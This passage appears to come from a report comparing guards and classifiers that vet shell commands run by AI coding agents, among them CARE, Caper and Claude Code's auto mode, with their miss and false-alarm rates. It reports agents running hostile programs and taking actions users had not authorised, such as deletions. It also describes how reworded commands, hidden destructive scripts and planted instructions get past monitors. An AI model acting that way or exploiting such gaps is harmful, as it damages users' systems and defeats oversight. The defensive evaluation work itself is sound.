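The researchers also report that another model had a detection rate of 99.3% at a false positive rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million. But the test contained only about 235,000 different harmless commands, so that rate corresponds to less than one false alarm, and the test is too small to confirm it. The researchers had also removed duplicates, so the test counts a wrongly flagged command only once, while a routine command could raise an alarm every time it ran.

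Changing the wording of the attack commands, but not their effect, reduced two models' accuracy to zero. Training on altered examples largely fixed this for the changes tested. These results come from before coding agents were common, and agents wrote neither the harmless commands nor the attacks, so they don't show how often such a model would flag an agent's normal work.

### Newer tests on shell commands

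*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven guards that inspect a command before it runs. The paper's own system, also called CARE, scores a command's structure, purpose and file paths with fixed rules and uses a language model only for borderline cases. The main test had 220 dangerous commands, including destructive ones and reverse shells, and 329 harmless ones. The table shows six of the guards.

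| Guard | Dangerous commands detected | Harmless commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
| OpenClaw4Layer, a set of rules | 57.3% | 0.3% |
| A general language model as judge | 67.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety model | 39.5% | 1.2% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.3% | 45.9% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

Granite Guardian detected the most attacks, but it flagged nearly half of the harmless commands. CARE flagged three of 329 harmless commands, or 0.9%, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.6%. At 0.9%, the company in the earlier example would have about 9,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. The researchers warn that their mix of commands doesn't represent real use, where far fewer are dangerous.

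CARE did worse on attacks from three other collections. On two of them, the general language model scored higher on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real.

In tests that used commands written by an agent, CARE blocked one command on 300 harmless tasks and Granite Guardian blocked 131. When the agent could make several attempts at each task, it completed 65.3% of the tasks with no guard and 49.3% with Granite Guardian.

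The researchers also had a model write 600 attack commands and ran them in an isolated container. With the version of CARE that uses only fixed rules, 37.3% of the attacks got past the guard and succeeded. This figure probably understates how many reverse shells CARE missed, because the container could not connect to outside servers, so a reverse shell that CARE wrongly allowed would usually have failed anyway.

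### Destructive code that the command doesn't show

A guard that reads only the command cannot judge what a script will do, or what it will fetch later, as in the 0DIN demonstration. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for destructive scripts. They built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a project's tool, and the tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command but without the destructive code, so a guard that blocks the twin has raised a false alarm.

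The paper's own system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with no network access, and records what changed. A language model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the results if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

| What decided whether the command could run | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
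|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | None |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's language model, given only the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, given predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, given observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE detected three quarters of the attacks in its own main test but made almost no difference in this one, because the command looked routine. Caper's language model could avoid most of the harm without seeing the command's effects, but only by also blocking most of the harmless counterparts. Observing the effects prevented more harm and reduced the false alarms, while predicting them only prevented more harm.

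Wu and colleagues also tested Caper on SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, 275 of which contained planted instructions. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step.

These results call for some caution because each task was run only once, and neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it. The 1.0% false alarm rate represents one false alarm in 102 tasks. The twins don't test whether Caper would wrongly block legitimate setup scripts that need the internet. In the 0DIN case, Caper would probably have recorded the script's attempt to look up a DNS record, but it could not have examined the payload, because the script couldn't fetch it without a network. Detection would then have depended on whether the language model flagged the lookup attempt alone as suspicious.

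Being able to read the code doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. The agents in the AI Now Institute's demonstration examined the hostile program and then ran it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published more error rates for auto mode than most vendors have for their detectors. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage decides quickly and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage analyses the same text more carefully.

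| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about one in nine of the unwanted actions that the first stage had correctly stopped. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so the second stage can't correct a mistake the first made because the dangerous code was in a file that neither could read.

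With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases were also mistakes by an uncompromised agent, such as a deletion the user hadn't authorised, so they don't directly measure how often the classifier misses attacks that use planted instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

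False alarms take up less of people's time in Claude Code than in a system that sends every alert to an analyst. Claude Code tells the agent why it blocked an action, and the agent usually finds another way. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk.

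Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, then attacked the classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these figures aren't the miss rate in real use.

Auto mode also stopped every attack in a separate test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the test is very weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

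An independent stress test gave much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The test's 253 actions came from requests for tasks such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Many of the requests left the target or scope unclear, which made the user's consent especially hard to judge.

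Part of the difference arises because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without the classifier checking the edits. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. Another AI model judged which actions were dangerous, with some human checking. The test predates the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks, so its figures may not apply to the current version.

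### Scanners for planted text and add-ons

Researchers have also published error rates for scanners that look for an attack before an agent writes any command. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors of planted instructions on harmless tool results and found false positive rates from 0% to over 90%.

One of these detectors, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in one benchmark and 66.9% of those in another. In the first benchmark, it would have stopped 69.1% of the agent's tasks. A low false positive rate on ordinary text therefore does not guarantee that a detector will suit an agent.

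A scanner can also have few false alarms because it detects very little. *MalTool* (2026) reports that in tests, VirusTotal flagged none of the harmless agent tools but missed nearly all the malicious ones. Two scanners that were more specialised often flagged 30% to over 50% of the harmless tools. *SkillGate* (2026) similarly found that one scanner flagged only 0.73% of harmless skill files but missed more than four in five malicious ones. SkillGate's own scanner flagged 1.13% of the harmless files, while two others flagged 17.4% and 50.4%.

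False alarm rates also depend on settings. *Parallax* (2026) describes a guard that blocked none of 50 legitimate agent actions in its normal configuration and 18 in its strictest.

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low error rate. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%. By the same calculation, showing that the rate was below 0.001% would take nearly 400,000 harmless samples without a false alarm. The researchers also generated the 270 skills themselves, and real skills more often start other programs or use the network.

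### Rules with no published error rates

The operating-system rules most directly aimed at reverse shells have the least published evidence about accuracy.

| Detector | Published evidence about errors | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-shell models (Trizna and colleagues) | Detection and false positive rates | Their developers |
| CARE | Detection and false positive rates | Its developers, and Wu and colleagues |
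| Caper | Harm and false block rates | Its developers |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Miss and false positive rates | Anthropic and outside researchers |
| Sophos' behavioural rules | Shares of alerts by category, but no error rates | Sophos |
| Sysdig's reverse-shell rules | A description of the false positive rate as low, with no figure | Sysdig |
| Elastic's rules for AI tools | Severity ratings and known causes of false alarms | Elastic |
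| Falco's redirection rule and Prempti | Advice on adjusting the rules, with no error rates | Nobody |

A rule may be accurate even if no one has published its error rate. Falco's redirection rule might fire rarely in a build container and every day on a developer's server, so a single published rate could mislead the owners of both.

An organisation can measure a rule's false positive rate by having the rule log events without blocking them for a few weeks, then dividing the number of false alarms by the number of harmless events the rule examined. It can't measure the miss rate this way, because an undetected attack raises no alarm. To measure the miss rate, it has to run harmless imitations of the attacks in an isolated copy of its systems and check which ones the rule detects.
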